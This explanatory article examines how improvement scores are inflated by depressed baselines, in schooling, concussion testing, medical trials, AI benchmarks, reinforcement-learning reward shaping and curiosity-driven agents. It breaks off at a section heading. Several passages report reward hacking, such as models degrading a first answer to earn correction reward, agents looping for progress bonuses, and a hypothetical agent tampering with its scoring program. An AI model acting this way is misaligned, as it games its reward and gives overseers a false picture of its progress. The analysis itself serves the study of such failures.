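# Gaming the baseline in improvement-based metrics across AI training and evaluation

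## Scores that measure improvement from a starting point

An improvement score measures how far a result is from a starting point. Suppose a pupil scores 70 on a mathematics test in June. The reported gain is 10 points if the school recorded a score of 60 the previous September, but 30 points if it recorded 40, even though the pupil can do the same mathematics in June in both cases.

People use such scores because a final result combines what someone contributed with what was already there. An effective school whose pupils arrive speaking little English may have lower average marks than a mediocre school in a wealthy suburb, so ranking schools by marks rewards the suburban school for its intake. Researchers who train an AI model with a new method have the same problem, because the model could already do part of the work and they want to know how much the method added. A firm that buys a programming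 assistant likewise wants to know how much faster its staff work than they would without it. Subtracting a starting value answers these questions, provided the starting value is right.

The *baseline* is that starting point, or any other value with which a later result is compared. It can be an earlier score of the same person or system, or it can come from a rival product, last year's model or a group of people working without the tool. A *level score* measures the result itself, such as the pupil's 70. An *improvement score* measures the difference between the result and the baseline, or their ratio, as when a program that took 100 seconds now takes 20 and its author reports a fivefold speedup. A *depressed baseline* is, or is measured as, worse than a fair comparison would give, whether or not anyone intended this.

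### Terms from AI and from trials

Much of the evidence on depressed baselines comes from artificial intelligence. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks, and fine-tuning as the further training of an existing model on additional data, either for a specific task or to make it more useful in general. Researchers commonly report the difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning.

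In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, a program or a person scores what it did with a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The learner's strategy for choosing actions is its policy, which *RLHF* (2025), a survey of methods for training models on human feedback, describes as a probability distribution over actions given the situation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a language model as the policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece of text as the action. Training pushes the policy towards whatever earns the most total reward. If the reward is the second attempt's score minus the first's, a worse first attempt raises it just as a better second attempt does.

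In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants either to a group that gets the treatment or to a control group that does not. Participants in both groups may recover, learn or tire during the trial, but these changes should be about the same in each group on average, so the difference between the groups' results estimates the treatment's effect. The control group's result is the baseline. A study that only measures the same people before and after treatment cannot separate the treatment's effect from these other changes.

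### Four routes to a low baseline

**Causing worse starting performance.** Some sports programmes test athletes' memory, balance and reaction times before the season and repeat the tests after a blow to the head. An athlete who does badly in the preseason test has a lower score to match after a concussion, and so may return to play sooner. Parents interviewed for *Navigating uncertainty*, a study of what families know about concussion management, raised this worry, and one described people who "low ball it on purpose". The interviews don't show how common this is.

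A trained model can end up doing much the same. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that marks part of an object in an image, then reconsiders and marks it again, and is rewarded for improving on its first attempt. The full design also compares the second attempt with a precomputed score from a strong outside system. When the researchers removed that outside reference, the overlap between the model's first answer and the correct region collapsed towards zero.

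An improvement score can be too high because the test understated how well the model performed at the start. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for mathematical and other reasoning. In most of them, the model's reported score before training was well below the score the same model had obtained in its developer's own release or in a standardised evaluation. The likely causes were prompts in the wrong format, code that failed to find the answer in the model's response, a sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) other than the recommended one, or a tight limit on length. Such choices of prompts, settings and tools are called elicitation. A model that solves a problem but writes the answer where the grading program does not look gets no credit, and if training then teaches it the expected layout, the gain looks like better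 reasoning. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured untrained one. Chandak and colleagues mostly compared published figures and had to guess at causes, so their analysis leaves the claimed gains unproven but does not show that every gain was zero.

**Selecting cases that happened to start badly.** Trials of pain treatments often admit only people who report at least 4 out of 10 on a pain scale, and people are more likely to volunteer when their pain is at its worst. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that many of them will report less pain at the next visit even without treatment, because they were first measured on a bad day. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to be less extreme when measured again, even if the underlying condition hasn't changed. Two blood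 pressure readings taken minutes apart rarely agree, and *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that the more extreme the first value, the larger the change to expect at the second. Averaging several baseline measurements reduces the effect, and *Could Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Be an Effective Treatment for Long COVID* recommends this along with randomisation and a suitable control group.

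AI developers also select cases where earlier models did badly, usually for the sensible reason that a test current models already pass leaves little to measure. The factual-accuracy test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. In this test, the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Each conversation was chosen because an older model had made an error in it, and that same model might well have done better on a second attempt.

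Test prompts can also be selected deliberately to defeat a particular model, in which case its low score is not due to chance alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that would normally refuse. Other AI models wrote the prompts and were instructed to defeat past GPT models. The two earlier models tested refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected, and it adds that their results do not represent ordinary use. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers not used in its training, so the improvement is not entirely due to how the prompts were selected, but its size on the fixed set of prompts is much harder to interpret.

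Two other benchmarks show how closely a test can be tailored to the model used to filter it. One part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, excludes every question that a version of GPT-3 got right. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that models of the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the part without this filter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) concerns legal multiple-choice questions, filtered until one model could no longer pick the answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 could still answer about half of them that way. If the filtering model's score is used as the baseline for a newer model, the measured improvement therefore includes the effect of the filter as well as any progress.

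When the baseline is a rival method, researchers can make their own method look better by choosing a weak rival. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, such as those that describe fluid flow. This research aims to solve the equations faster than standard numerical solvers, which serve as the baseline. They found 82 articles that made this comparison, and 76 claimed to beat the standard solver. Of those 76, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning one whose performance the comparison underestimated.

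Two mistakes explain the count. Many articles timed a standard solver at high accuracy and the machine-learning solver at low accuracy, even though the standard solver can also give up accuracy for speed. That difference in accuracy alone can change a solver's speed by orders of magnitude. Other articles used a numerical method far slower than the best available for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim then repeated the comparisons from ten articles, mostly highly cited ones, with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. Across the review, articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

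Some articles combined the two routes. They timed solvers at the wrong accuracy, which is a measurement fault, and they also chose slow solvers as rivals. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that researchers usually choose which competitors to include and then re-score those competitors themselves while running their own preferred model, which leaves room for both problems.

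### Gaming, learned exploitation and honest error

When a baseline is 40 but should have been 60, the score alone is not enough to tell why. The cause may be deliberate gaming, in which a person who understands the score lowers the baseline on purpose, as parents suspect some athletes of doing. Or it may be learned exploitation, in which an optimisation process arrives at the same behaviour because it increases the reward. Nobody has to plan this, and the model doesn't need a concept of a score. Attempts that start badly and end well receive more reward, so training makes bad starts more frequent.

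In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a language model to answer a question, argue against its answer and then settle on a final one. They reward the model for correcting a flawed first answer, so it can increase its reward by making the first answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They write that they have observed this exploit in their codebase. They therefore checked first-answer accuracy at matched points in training, and it did not fall in the runs they report. They could check this because the first answer has its own absolute score, which also counts toward the reward.

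A baseline score can be inaccurate even when no person or optimiser is gaming it. In preseason concussion tests, some players in Australia's top women's rugby league competition had poor recall, poor balance and long lists of symptoms. *Sport Concussion Assessment Tool-5th Edition (SCAT5)* attributes such results largely to the circumstances of the day. Someone who saw only the scores could conclude that these players had deliberately done badly.

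In research comparisons, it is harder to tell whether a weak baseline was meant to mislead. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that researchers who introduce a new method spend most of their energy on it, and may unintentionally run its competitors with poor settings or in a version that experts know to be inferior. Researchers look for a bug when their own method does badly but not when a competitor does, because that looks like success, so honest mistakes can accumulate in their method's favor. McGreivy and Hakim blame the weak baselines in their field largely on researchers' freedom in setting up comparisons and a bias towards positive results, neither of which requires an intention to mislead. Three of the articles they reviewed are harder to explain as honest mistakes, because the abstract gave the performance against a weaker baseline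 while the results section or an appendix contained a stronger one. These researchers had the better comparison available, but we can only infer whether they meant to mislead.

Telling the causes apart requires evidence from outside the score. The software tested in *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* includes a hidden check in which the user moves a slider until two circles look the same size. Concussed and healthy people do about equally well at it, so a very poor result suggests that the person is failing on purpose. The cause also determines which remedies might work. The threat of suspension may deter an athlete, but it won't fix a program that misreads answers. A policy that has learned to start badly will keep doing so until someone changes the reward.

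### Which way the incentive points

Some developers prefer a high baseline to a low one. Suppose that 50% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with help from a new AI model, 45% with an older model and a search engine, and 20% with a textbook alone. A company selling the new model as a productivity tool would want to report the 30-point gain over the textbook. A developer who has to show that the model adds little danger would prefer to report the 5-point gain over the older model and search engine.

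The second comparison has a recognised rationale in marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that definition, the stronger baseline is the relevant one if the older model is available to the people in question and helps them as much as claimed. Overstating that baseline would hide added danger, just as understating a baseline exaggerates progress. A developer can have both incentives at once, because safety gains look larger against a weak predecessor and added danger looks smaller against a capable one.

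In concussion testing, too, people can have reasons to want either a low or a high baseline. An athlete who wants to play again benefits from a poor score before the injury. *Diagnostic accuracy of tablet-based software for the detection of concussion* notes that someone with an insurance claim may instead have reason to do badly after the injury, in which case a high baseline makes the loss look bigger.

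## The arithmetic of rewarding change

If y is a result and b is its baseline, the improvement score is y − b. Suppose a pupil can work hard all year and finish on 70, or coast and finish on 55. If the baseline, measured in September, was 40, hard work earns a gain of 30 and coasting a gain of 15. If it was 60, the gains are 10 and −5. Hard work is 15 points ahead either way, because subtracting the same number from every option's score can't change which option is best.

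Now suppose the pupil can also deliberately score 20 instead of 40 on the September test. A pupil who does this and then coasts gains 35 points, more than one who takes the test honestly and works hard all year. Working hard still adds 15 points, so the pupil has as much reason to learn mathematics as before, but failing the first test also adds points and takes much less effort.

An improvement score y − b meets the *independence condition* when nothing the scored party does can change b. Maximising y − b is then the same as maximising y. The baseline may differ from pupil to pupil and may depend partly on luck, as long as the pupil's own choices don't affect it. When the condition fails, the scored party can gain as much by lowering b by a point as by raising y by a point. Choosing the comparison also counts as changing b. The researchers in McGreivy and Hakim's review who picked slow rival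 solvers raised their improvement scores without slowing any solver down.

### Paying for progress step by step

In reinforcement learning, designers often reward incremental improvement. A long task may take hundreds of actions, and an agent rewarded only for finished work learns nothing until it finishes something. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) quantify this problem in *Tev*, where they train language-model agents on long computer tasks. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. With eight attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time.

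Designers add a reward for progress. Let Φ measure how far along the work is, and let each step's reward be the signed change in Φ. If Φ goes 0, 1, 0, 1, the rewards are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to 1, the end value minus the starting value. This is a telescoping sum, in which every value in between cancels out because it is added when the agent reaches it and subtracted when the agent leaves it. The agent therefore gets no net reward for taking a detour or for wrecking finished work and redoing it.

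Hu and colleagues use a reward of this kind. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with a known correct solution and gives them a progress score between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent destroys finished work. The agent cannot lower its starting point, because the files are still untouched when the starting score is set, and that score is 0, the lowest possible. Two attempts that end with the same files earn the same progress reward, whatever happened on the way.

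The sum no longer telescopes if the designer rewards gains but doesn't penalize losses. An agent whose score goes 0, 1, 0, 1 then earns 2, although its net gain is 1. In general, a gains-only reward equals the net change plus the total size of all the falls, so an agent earns an extra point for each point it loses and regains.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had this problem with an agent learning to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded progress towards the goal and did not penalise riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected reward while riding towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away.

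*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives an example in which each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move toward the goal also earns a 3-point bonus, a move forward gains 2 points overall, while a move back still loses 1. An agent that shuttles back and forth therefore gains 1 point per round trip and, given enough time, collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If each move back loses an additional 3 points, a round trip loses 2 points, the same as with no bonus.

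Modern learning algorithms also learn to collect improvement bonuses without completing the task. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in a small grid world, where the agent must find the one opening in a wall or a line of lava and reach the far corner. In 20 runs, they gave a bonus for every step that shortened the straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for steps that lengthened it. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and after training they moved in loops in almost every episode. Agents trained without any bonus ended with a success rate of 100% in the wall version and 76% in the lava version. The researchers calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns about 2.0 in bonus, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

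A designer could instead reward only new records. The path 0, 1, 0, 1 then receives 1, because the second rise only returns to a level the agent had already reached. However, the path 0, 1, 0 also receives 1, although the agent ends where it began. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that an agent can't collect one-time milestone bonuses repeatedly, but that these bonuses can still change which course of action it prefers.

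### Discounting and potential-based shaping

Even signed changes leak a little once rewards lose value with delay. Most reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), for each step the agent has to wait. With γ = 0.9, a rise of 1 now and a fall of 1 one step later net 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent profits from going nowhere. Collecting the terms over a long run shows where the profit comes from. The discounted total is

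−Φ(start) + (1 − γ) × [Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + γ²Φ₃ + …],

where Φ₁ is the progress score after the first step, Φ₂ the score after the second, and so on. The agent in effect earns a tenth of its progress score at every step, which favours staying in places that look advanced. That is a handicap if the task requires walking away from the goal for a while to get round a wall.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to remove the leak. They call Φ a potential, by which they mean any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

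F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The only change is the γ in front of the first term. With γ = 0.9, a rise from 0 to 1 now earns a reward of 0.9. The fall back to 0 one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −0.9, so the round trip nets zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added.

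The theorem guarantees that a policy is optimal with the bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. This holds even if Φ is a poor measure of progress. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace several well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that lack this form.

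The proof is another telescoping sum. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. After T steps, everything in the middle has cancelled and the total bonus is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in every end state. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent acts. The agent is therefore maximising y − b, where y is its ordinary reward and b is the potential of its starting state, so the independence condition holds. Klassen sets out a version of the proof that applies the same argument at each state. The bonus lowers the best total the agent can still earn from state s by exactly Φ(s), whichever action it takes next, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

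The guarantee covers the best policy but not how a learner gets there. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task, the potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and was set to zero in end states, as the theorem requires. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so doing it halfway along the route raises the potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of about 0.5. The best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying earns no more bonus than reaching the goal, so a fully trained agent has no reason to do it. But an untrained agent responds to individual steps, and when the potential used straight-line distance, the share of early training episodes that ended in lava rose from 23% to 53%. When it used the shortest walkable route, the share rose only to 29%, and those agents ended training with a success rate of 93%, against 76% without a bonus.

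### What the theorem takes for granted

The constant −Φ(s₀) drops out of the comparison only if the agent cannot influence s₀. An agent that can act before the first measurement gains 0.2 by lowering the starting potential by 0.2. It has the same opportunity if each episode begins where the last one ended. When Φ is set to zero at the end of an episode, the agent loses no bonus by leaving a mess, and the next episode starts from a lower potential. A language model that earns a bonus when its second answer beats its first is in a similar position, because it writes the answer that sets the baseline. An organisation whose targets rise with its past results also influences its own baseline.

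The potential must also stay fixed or change only in a restricted way. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews an extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows Φ to change during training, provided that the value added when the agent arrives in a state equals the value subtracted when it leaves. If the two can differ, the agent can gain reward from the difference. Suppose it arrives in a state that scores 0.6 and then interferes with the scoring program, so that the same state scores 0.4 when it leaves. If the next state scores 0.6, the agent has gained 0.2 (ignoring discounting) without doing any work, and it can do this repeatedly.

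Φ can depend on the learner, such as on its current policy or value estimates. Bahrpeyma argues that nobody should then claim the guarantee for the original task. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers a potential based on how close a language model is to finishing its response, raises the same concern about updating the potential and the policy together. Rewards for falling prediction error are vulnerable to this problem because the error depends on what the learner currently predicts.

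The end of the task also needs care, because the agent influences where it finishes. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form of the requirement. The terms left over after cancelling must together have the same expected value for every action the agent could take at that point. One way to achieve this is to set the final potential to zero. Another is to let both leftover terms depend on the action, provided the dependence cancels. This is the independence condition again, with the leftover terms as the baseline.

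Designers sometimes break the end rule on purpose. Hu and colleagues keep the final progress score in the reward so that a failed attempt that made a lot of progress scores higher than one that made none. An attempt that passes receives 1.25, and one that fails receives at most 0.25, so no single failure outscores a success. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that average reward can still favor the wrong policy. A policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.125, while one that always completes 80% of the work but never passes averages 0.2.

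### Differences, ratios and normalised gain

Subtraction isn't the only way to compare a result with its baseline. A pupil who starts on 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, so raw gains put strong starters at a disadvantage. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, dealt with this by dividing the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (maximum − before).

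Hake collected test results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. Traditional lecture courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and courses built around discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Teachers volunteered the data, and Hake expected this to favour outstanding courses. The argument for normalised gain was that it hardly depended on a class's starting score. Across the courses, its correlation with the score before teaching was +0.02, compared with −0.49 for the raw gain and +0.55 for the final score.

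Normalised gain is useful for comparing classes with different starting points, but a wrong baseline still distorts it. If the final score is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and someone records a true baseline of 0.4 as 0.2, the normalised gain rises from about 0.33 to 0.5.

| Score | Baseline 0.4 | Baseline 0.2 | Payoff from lowering the baseline, relative to raising the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, y − b | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
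| Ratio, y / b | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Normalised gain, (y − b) / (1 − b) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The last column compares the effect of a small cut in the baseline with that of an equally small rise in the result, starting from the true baseline of 0.4. Under a ratio, cutting the baseline raises the score 1.5 times as much as improving the result. That figure always equals the ratio, so the temptation to lower the baseline grows with the improvement already reported. Under normalised gain, the figure is one minus the gain. It falls to zero for a perfect result, which has a normalised gain of 1 from any baseline below the maximum. For any lesser result, a lower baseline still raises the score, and the smaller effect may not deter someone who can lower the baseline without effort.

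Small errors in the baseline matter most at the ends of the scale. If the final score is 0.6 and the baseline is 0.02, recording the baseline as 0.01 turns a 30-fold improvement into a 60-fold one, but increases the difference between the two scores by only 0.01. Normalised gain is most sensitive to baseline errors near the top of the scale. A final score of 0.95 gives a gain of 0.50 from a baseline of 0.9 and 0.75 from a baseline of 0.8.

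The choice of formula can also affect where effort goes when nobody can change the baseline. A teacher who raises one pupil's score by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the total of raw differences, whoever the pupil is. In normalised gain, the same 0.05 counts as 0.25 for a pupil who started on 0.8 and about 0.06 for one who started on 0.2. With ratios, the two figures are swapped. So with fixed baselines, all three formulas favour the same choice for a single pupil, but for a whole class only the raw difference is sure to favour the choice with the highest total score.

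Researchers disagree about how far this skews real comparisons. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, used data from 4,551 students in 89 university science and mathematics courses to compare normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores. They concluded that normalised gain favours groups that start high, whereas an earlier analysis by Marx and Cummings had found a bias towards low starters. Cohen's d also has faults, such as exaggerating effects in small samples. The choice of formula can decide a study's conclusion. Nissen and colleagues cite work by Willoughby and Metz in which male students appeared to learn more than female students when measured by normalised gain, but not when measured by other gain formulas, course grades or individual exams.

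## Curious agents rewarded for learning progress

Potential-based shaping needs a designer who can specify in advance what counts as progress towards the goal. When nobody can, the agent has to explore, and researchers often encourage this with an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's own software calculates from the agent's observations. Many curious agents combine a *world model*, which learns to predict the next observation, such as the next camera image, with a policy, which learns to choose actions. The policy's reward depends on how accurately the world model predicts.

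### From prediction error to learning progress

The simplest design rewards the policy for the world model's errors, which sends the agent to places the model can't yet predict well. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes a 1990 agent of this kind. The design assumed the model would improve wherever its errors were large. That assumption fails if the errors come from randomness, or from a pattern too complicated for the model to learn.

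The usual illustration is a television showing static. Suppose the model's error on static is 0.9 at every viewing, while its error in an unfamiliar corridor starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.1 as it learns the place. An agent rewarded for error does best by leaving the corridor to watch static forever. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) reproduced curious agents' fixation on randomness, using a simulated room. The agent stood in the middle and could watch one quarter of the room at a time. One quarter contained a ball moving at random, while another contained balls with learnable behaviour, such as one chasing the other. Agents rewarded for prediction error fixated on the random ball, and their world models learned more slowly than those of agents that turned at random.

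In 1991 Schmidhuber switched to rewarding improvement:

reward = old model's loss − new model's loss.

The loss measures prediction error, and the new model is the old one after some more training. The agent now earns nothing on average from static, because neither model can predict it. It earns up to 0.8 in total from the corridor, and nothing after that. Schmidhuber describes a world with red boxes, each containing a new pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes full of noise. The best policy there is to open the next unopened red box.

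Subtracting the old model's loss removes the agent's incentive to watch static, but it also gives the reward a baseline. The old model learned from observations that the agent chose, so the agent's behaviour affects both losses and the independence condition fails.

### Which old model, and which data

Schmidhuber's general version of the reward uses compression. A model that predicts data well can also store it in less space, because it only has to record the places where its predictions go wrong. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to describe a model p and, with its help, the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. The reward after observation t + 1 is

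r = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) − C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).

If the old model needs 1,000 bits to encode the history and the new one needs 700, the agent receives a reward of 300. Schmidhuber insists that both models be tested on the same data, the whole history including the latest observation. The computation this test requires grows with the length of the history, so the systems built in the 1990s used only parts of it.

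Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), who worked on robots that choose their own activities, compared errors from two periods instead of keeping an old model. Their method divides the robot's possible situations into regions and records the recent errors in each. Progress in a region is the average error over an earlier window minus the average over the latest one, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 counts as 0.2. Because the two windows contain different observations, a robot that happens to meet the hard cases in a region first and the easy ones later will appear to have learned something. Smaller regions reduce this effect.

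Kim and colleagues do keep an old model, but one that slowly follows the new one. After every update, their method, γ-Progress, sets

θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new,

where θ stands for a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With γ = 0.999, the old model moves a thousandth of the way towards the new one each time. Both then predict the same recent observations. A rival version kept the old model just one update behind, and the two were often too similar for the difference in their losses to guide the agent. A slower baseline gives a stronger signal, although an improvement then keeps earning reward until the old model catches up. γ-Progress learned faster than the one-update version in all eight settings tested, and faster than a well-known novelty method in seven. Kim and colleagues based these comparisons on the best five of ten runs, so they don't show how often a method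 fails.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces Learning Progress Monitoring, which measures improvement without storing an old model. The method trains a second network on a queue of errors that the world model made before its latest update. This error model estimates how large the previous world model's error would have been, given what the agent saw and did. The reward is the estimate minus the current model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale, so halving the error gives the same reward whether it was large or small.

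The estimate is an average over old models because any single one may happen to have predicted well, which can make the difference negative even though the new data were informative. Hou and colleagues prove that with the average, the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, and is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. The proof assumes a simple form of noise and covers only the data used for the comparison.

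Learning Progress Monitoring handled noise well in experiments. Each method had ten runs in a maze with 2,176 places to visit. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring reached an average of 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced their view with a random photograph. Both were the best results in their setting. Without noise, a method that rewards places unlike those visited earlier in the same episode did slightly better, with 1,276 places. On three Atari video games, each with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six settings. The strongest method on the ordinary version of Space Invaders lost its entire score in the noisy version, while Learning Progress Monitoring lost 3.9%.

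Hou and colleagues tested noise but not forgetting, which their baseline may handle less well. Suppose the world model forgets a room while the agent is elsewhere. When the agent returns, it should at first lose reward, because the error model still predicts the low error of the last visit. But the error model learns from a limited queue of recent errors, so it can forget the room too. The agent would then earn reward again for relearning the room.

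### Two tasks that interfere

A neural network stores what it has learned in shared weights, so training on one thing can damage what it learned about another. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that this happens even when the data source and the task stay the same. New learning can also improve performance on earlier tasks, in which case the problem below doesn't arise.

Suppose tasks A and B interfere. After a block of practice on A, the agent's error is 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B. After a block on B, it is 0.6 on A and 0.2 on B. If the agent alternates between the tasks and the reward counts only the task being practised, each block earns 0.4 for reducing that task's error from 0.6 to 0.2. The error on the other task rises by 0.4 at the same time, but this doesn't reduce the reward. After a hundred blocks the agent has earned 40, and the two errors still add up to 0.8.

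Now suppose practising a mixture of A and B would bring both errors to 0.3. Their sum would fall to 0.6, lower than alternating ever achieves. The mixture would earn 0.2 once and then nothing, so the reward favours alternating from the first block onwards. The reward includes gains but not losses, like the one that kept Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circling.

An agent can fall into this cycle without planning to forget, just by going wherever the loss is currently falling fastest. Once it has learned A, A yields no more reward, while B has become learnable again.

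Testing both models on the same data does not prevent this. On data from B, the old model's error is 0.6 and the new model's is 0.2, so the difference is still 0.4. Updating the old model slowly helps for a while, because it retains B after the new model has forgotten it, so an agent that returns early loses reward. If the agent stays away long enough, the old model forgets B as well.

Schmidhuber's test on the whole history does better, but it can still leak. Suppose the history holds 100 observations from each task, the agent has just practised A, and the cost is the sum of the errors. The agent now collects 100 more observations from B and trains on them:

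- The old model's cost is 100 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.6 = 140.
- The new model's cost is 100 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.2 = 100.

The agent earns 40. When it goes back to A and collects 100 observations there, each task has 200, both models have a loss of 160 and the reward is zero. A full cycle therefore earns 40, although the errors return to their starting values. A reward that counted only the newly collected observations would have given 80. The cycle earns a reward because the agent adds to the test data, always for the task it is about to relearn. This also depends on the learner training mainly on its latest data. A learner that retrained on the whole stored history would be less likely to swing between the two tasks.

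### Forgetting in trained agents

Forgetting does raise curiosity rewards in practice. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) examined an agent playing the video game Jamesbond. The agent's reward was a prediction error that is high in unfamiliar scenes and falls as the agent sees them more often. The researchers recorded one episode and calculated the reward for its scenes using the predictor from three points in training. The reward was lower after 60 million frames than after 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million, apparently because the predictor had forgotten the scenes. This agent was rewarded for error rather than progress, but a progress reward would use the same raised error as a worse starting point for measuring improvement.

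The closest thing to the two-task cycle comes from the video game Minecraft. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained an agent to obtain any of 107 items on request. Many items require others first, so at any moment the agent can learn only a few of them. A program chose which items to practise, favouring those on which the agent's success rate was changing. Favouring items near a fixed success rate, such as 20%, would have worked less well. If the agent can find jungle wood only when it starts in a jungle, and 20% of games start there, its success rate for jungle wood stays at 20% even after it has nothing left to learn.

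The program kept a fast and a slow running average of success on each item, with the slow one as the baseline, and took the difference as learning progress. In one version, it counted only rises in the success rate, and the agent repeatedly forgot a large share of the items and relearned them. In the other, it also counted falls, which prevented these cycles by bringing forgotten items up for practice sooner. With an added bonus for exploring, that agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5% of the time. An agent that practised all items equally, without the bonus, learned 17. Each run took three weeks on 32 graphics processors. Kanitscheider and colleagues report one run of each version but say results varied little between runs.

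*Absolute learning progress* counts falls as well as rises by measuring the size of a change without its sign. *CURIOUS* (2018) uses learning progress in a similar way for a simulated robot that learns to reach for, push and stack cubes. When training on other skills made the robot forget one it had mastered, the measured progress on that skill rose and the robot practised it more. The researchers could not trigger forgetting on demand, so they also simulated a faulty sensor to test whether the robot would detect the problem and recover.

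In both systems, a loss of skill is a useful signal because the agent can usually regain a skill it has lost. The same measure makes a poor reward, as the two earlier tasks illustrate.

| What earns reward | One block of B, then one of A | Changing once to mixed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Signed change, current task only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Signed change, both tasks | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rises in skill only, both tasks | 0.8 | 0.3 |
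| Absolute change, both tasks | 1.6 | 0.4 |

When absolute change is rewarded, the agent gets reward for forgetting a task and again for relearning it, so alternating yields twice as much reward as it would if only improvements counted. Noise also produces reward again. If the measured error on an unlearnable task rises by 0.05 and then falls by 0.05, the signed changes cancel but the absolute ones add up. Averaging over many attempts reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 agents received an absolute value as its reward, based on how much training was expected to change the model's predictions. In principle, that reward has the same weakness, since a prediction can also change for the worse.

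None of these experiments shows an agent that forgot *in order to* be rewarded for relearning. The Minecraft agent's cycles came from the rule for choosing items, and its own reward did not depend on learning progress. Deliberate forgetting, in which a policy learns to damage the world model to earn more reward later, appears to be hypothetical so far. It would also be hard to learn, because reinforcement learning usually credits an action for rewards that arrive soon afterwards, while forgetting and relearning a task can take thousands of training steps. This would be less of a problem for algorithms that plan over longer periods, and passive cycles of forgetting and relearning require no such planning.

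### Data that become easy once a key arrives

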